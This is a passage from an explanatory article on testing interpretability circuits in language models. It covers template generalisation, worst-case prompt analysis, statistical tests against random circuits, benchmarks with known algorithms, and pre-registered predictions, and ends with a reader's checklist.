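| No words between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | 73% | 82% |

This is good evidence that the circuit is not specific to one template. The circuit also worked with new subjects (82% sufficiency) and new verbs (85%), though all the nouns and verbs in the templates were still single tokens.

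Yao and colleagues also tested six variations of the original template, such as adding an adjective or a longer phrase before the verb. Sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88% in five of them but fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb. In that case, the gap after swapping was still positive, at 0.56, so on average the model still preferred the original verb. They suggest that the last neurons in the circuit may work only when the verb comes directly after a noun phrase. If they had tested only the original template, readers would have had no reason to suspect this limit.

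New templates help rule out a rival algorithm only if it gives different answers on them. In all four synthetic sentence forms, the subject is also the first noun, so a model that made the verb agree with the first noun would do just as well. One of the six changes put a place phrase at the front. If that phrase contained a noun, as in "In the kitchen, the key to the cabinet", the subject rule and the first-noun rule would give different predictions. The verb still changed when only the subject changed, which counts against the first-noun rule.

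Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic about finding one circuit for a whole task. In GPT-2 Small, they found a separate agreement circuit for each prompt, and the circuits fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They doubt that researchers can find one circuit that covers the countless ways to phrase a task. But their evidence is mostly about overlap, which doesn't reliably show whether two circuits do the same thing.

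Yao and colleagues measured transfer directly, though in a different model. Activations from prepositional sentences controlled the verb in sentences with subject and object relative clauses, with sufficiencies of 78% and 72% respectively. Activations from the simplest sentences, which have nothing between subject and verb, transferred less well to the other forms, with sufficiencies of 53% to 59%. Marks and colleagues found that their circuits for prepositional phrases and relative clauses shared much more with each other than with the circuit for the simplest sentences. So some forms of agreement probably share most of a mechanism, but the simplest form is a poor basis for claims about the others.

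A low score on a new template can also mislead. Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90 on its own template and 0.60 on a new one, but a circuit found on the new template scores only 0.65 there. The original circuit's score fell by 0.30, but it is only 0.05 below the new circuit's score. The new template may be harder for the discovery method, so researchers should report both comparisons. *CircuitKIT* (2026) provides a toolkit that partly automates this kind of test by scoring an IOI circuit on sentences with a longer context, without searching for a new circuit. S2 Hacking can produce scores far above 1, so the toolkit's users should be as wary of those as of low scores.

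### Looking at the worst prompts

Averages over a dataset can hide a small group of prompts on which a circuit behaves nothing like the model. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for such prompts in three published circuits, for IOI, greater-than and docstrings. For each task, they took 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 corrupted prompts and combined them in every possible way, which gave a million pairs. They ran the full model on the ordinary prompt, ran the circuit with everything outside it set to its activations on the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the two outputs:

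| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the averages are high. If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%. The averages are high partly because the test is severe, since the two prompts in an IOI pair could also mention different places and objects.

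The worst IOI cases often involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, and the pattern was even clearer in earlier runs that used a fixed corrupted prompt. Zhang and colleagues later found that the object affects the model's errors, which also suggests that the circuit leaves out something that responds to the object. Their finding doesn't show that romance is the relevant property.

The docstring circuit failed in a different way. In seven of the ten worst cases, the corrupted prompt was the same function definition, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" as the next argument. That word did not appear in the ordinary prompt, so it could only have come from the components outside the circuit, which had activations from the corrupted prompt. If those components played no part in the task, their activations should not have changed the answer, so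 the circuit probably left out something important.

The greater-than circuit was more robust. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's. Those cases also had a simple explanation that researchers could have predicted. The ordinary prompt had a late start year such as 94, which allows few valid endings, while the corrupted prompt's year ended in 01, which allows nearly all of them.

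uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many prompts a worst-case test needs. To find an upper bound on the p-th percentile, they take n independent samples, sort them, and pick the one at position k = (p + ε) × n, rounded up. Here ε is a small safety margin. The chosen value is at least as high as the true percentile unless k or more samples fall below that percentile, so

probability that the bound holds = P(X ≤ k − 1), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p

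For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, 1,049 samples give 95% confidence. With the samples ranked from lowest to highest divergence, the bound's position is 0.995 × 1,049, which rounds up to 1,044, so the bound is the sixth-highest divergence. It fails only if five or fewer of the samples come from the worst 1% of cases, when we would expect about ten. Looser bounds need far fewer samples. With a margin of 0.04, the highest divergence among 59 samples is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.

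The million pairs were not independent, because each prompt appeared in a thousand of them. Treating them as only 1,000 samples gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with the same margin. However large the sample, the rule doesn't bound how bad the remaining 1% can be, and it covers only prompts from the same generator, which in the IOI test used just eight objects.

Researchers should be careful about what they count as a bad case. Wu and colleagues found that extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts often come from dividing by a number close to zero. If the corruption changes the model's metric by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Reporting the raw difference as well avoids these false alarms. A pattern in the ten worst cases is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on new prompts, since almost any ten sentences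 will have something in common.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests for a circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower. They allowed anything between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- **Independence:** after they remove the circuit, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
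- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection they had added at random.

These tests covered six circuits. Two were synthetic, in transformers that researchers had built directly from short programs. The other four came from trained models and included one for induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
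|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits, which were known to be right, passed every test, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The other circuits may still have value despite their failures. Part of the problem was excess size, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

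They also ran two more lenient tests against random circuits. In the first, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. In the second, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit no longer passed the second test when the random circuits could include connections from anywhere in the model.

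These comparisons guard against mistaking a chance result for a discovery, and they require only computing time. But a random circuit is a weak baseline, and outperforming one doesn't show which of two candidate algorithms the model uses.

A circuit passes the strict test for equivalence or independence when researchers find no significant difference or relationship, so passing is easier with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. They also used the original datasets, so their tests share any bias in the prompts.

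Researchers should also report how well a circuit performs on new prompts, because the more faithful of two circuits can perform worse on them. In one setting in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, when the more faithful circuit performed worse, the gap averaged 11.75 percentage points.

### Testing methods on known algorithms

Researchers have often judged discovery methods by whether they recover circuits that people found by hand, which is circular if those circuits are wrong. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, avoid this by training models to use a chosen algorithm. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow short programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training has four parts:

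1. They assign each step of the program to particular components of the transformer.
2. They replace one of those components' activations with its activations on another input, and train the model to respond as the program would if they had changed the same step.
3. They do the same with components that have no assigned step, and penalise the model if its answer changes.
4. They also train the model to give correct answers when they change nothing.

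The third part is the main addition to an earlier method. Without it, a model could produce the right answers partly through components outside the intended circuit.

Researchers tested five circuit discovery methods on 16 of the models with known algorithms. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, but was not statistically distinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Earlier comparisons, which mainly used circuits people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

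A method that succeeds on these models may not succeed on larger ones. Each model is tiny and performs one task, while a language model handles many tasks with the same components. The models' gradients were also unusually small, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues trained the models until they matched the program perfectly, and this may have disadvantaged some gradient-based methods. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros, some components outside the intended circuits affected the answers, so even these algorithms may not be perfectly known.

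Mueller and colleagues built a model with a known IOI circuit and checked whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. Exact patching of each connection scored 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random rankings and 1 for a perfect ranking. Yet on IOI in GPT-2 Small, it produced the most faithful circuits of any method. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the poor score. The two measures also differ. Perhaps the method works better on GPT-2 Small, or perhaps it finds circuits there that are faithful but wrong. The faithfulness score can't settle this because the true circuit in GPT-2 Small is unknown.

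If a known model uses the expected IOI algorithm by design, a method that finds the algorithm can recognise it when it is present, but might also report it when it is absent. A better test would use two models that give the same answers by different algorithms. Makou and colleagues did something similar when they trained models to follow two different rules, though each rule had its own cue.

### Predicting failures in advance

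Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They want interpretations to predict which inputs a model will fail on before anyone has seen those failures.

One example is a neuron in a translation model. In the imagined data, every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. The neuron is active whenever the model writes "el doctor", the masculine form in Spanish, so it might detect doctors or it might detect men. Both interpretations fit the data and would pass a replication on similar data. But if the neuron detects doctors, it should also be active for a woman who is a doctor, and if it detects men, it shouldn't. The difference matters in practice because only the doctor interpretation would mean that the model infers a person's gender from their job.

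Lee and colleagues rated four common families of interpretability methods and concluded that none met all three standards. Their ratings are judgements from a position paper and include several "maybes", but the argument for prediction doesn't depend on them. Once researchers have seen the results, they can usually make their explanation fit. If they write down a prediction first, readers can see which results would have counted against the explanation.

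Predictions are more useful if they include numbers. If Wang and colleagues had written down the error rate that their three steps implied for DoubleIO sentences, about 50%, the observed 23.4% would immediately have counted as evidence against those steps.

Researchers can make a prediction of this kind from the adverb result. If the last neurons in the agreement circuit work only directly after a noun phrase, the circuit should also do badly on "The key to the cabinet, however,". If the adverb itself is the problem, the circuit should do equally badly when the adverb comes earlier in the sentence. Writing these predictions down takes a few minutes. Working out what a rival explanation would predict is harder, but it is necessary because a result that both explanations predict can't favour either.

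### Limits of these practices

Researchers also choose the prompts for their tests. Yao and colleagues designed the six changes to their template and wrote the second sentence of each WikiText pair by hand. They also acknowledge making several judgement calls when building the circuit. A private test set or one written by another team reduces this problem, but the other team may share the same expectations. Prompts are no longer held out once researchers have used the results on them to revise the circuit.

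More varied data can make the explanation worse, because a circuit found on ten templates may combine several mechanisms, as in two of the groups that Marks and colleagues examined. One solution is to find a circuit on a single template and use the others only for testing. Another is to group the prompts before discovery, though this has the same limitations as any clustering.

These practices are hardest to apply to open-ended answers. An agreement test compares a few verb forms, but a summary of a news article has no single correct next word. Marks and colleagues score the word that came next in the text, which treats every reasonable alternative as a mistake. KL divergence doesn't require a correct answer, but it penalises a circuit that gives "large" a higher probability than "big" when the full model does the reverse. Both measures also cover only one token at a time. So far, the best-tested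 practices apply to short, clearly defined tasks, the same kind that made circular reasoning likely.

### A checklist for reading a circuit paper

1. Do the researchers name a rival algorithm, and do some prompts separate it from theirs?
2. Why did they choose this task?
3. How many prompts did each filter remove, and does the circuit change without the filter?
4. Does the circuit change when they draw a new sample of prompts?
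5. Did they test it on sentence forms that they hadn't used to find it, and who wrote those sentences?
6. Do they show the worst cases as well as the average?
7. Does the circuit reproduce the model's errors?
8. Does it beat random circuits of the same size or larger?
9. Has the discovery method worked on models with a known algorithm, including ones that don't use the expected algorithm?
10. Did they write down a prediction that could have failed?
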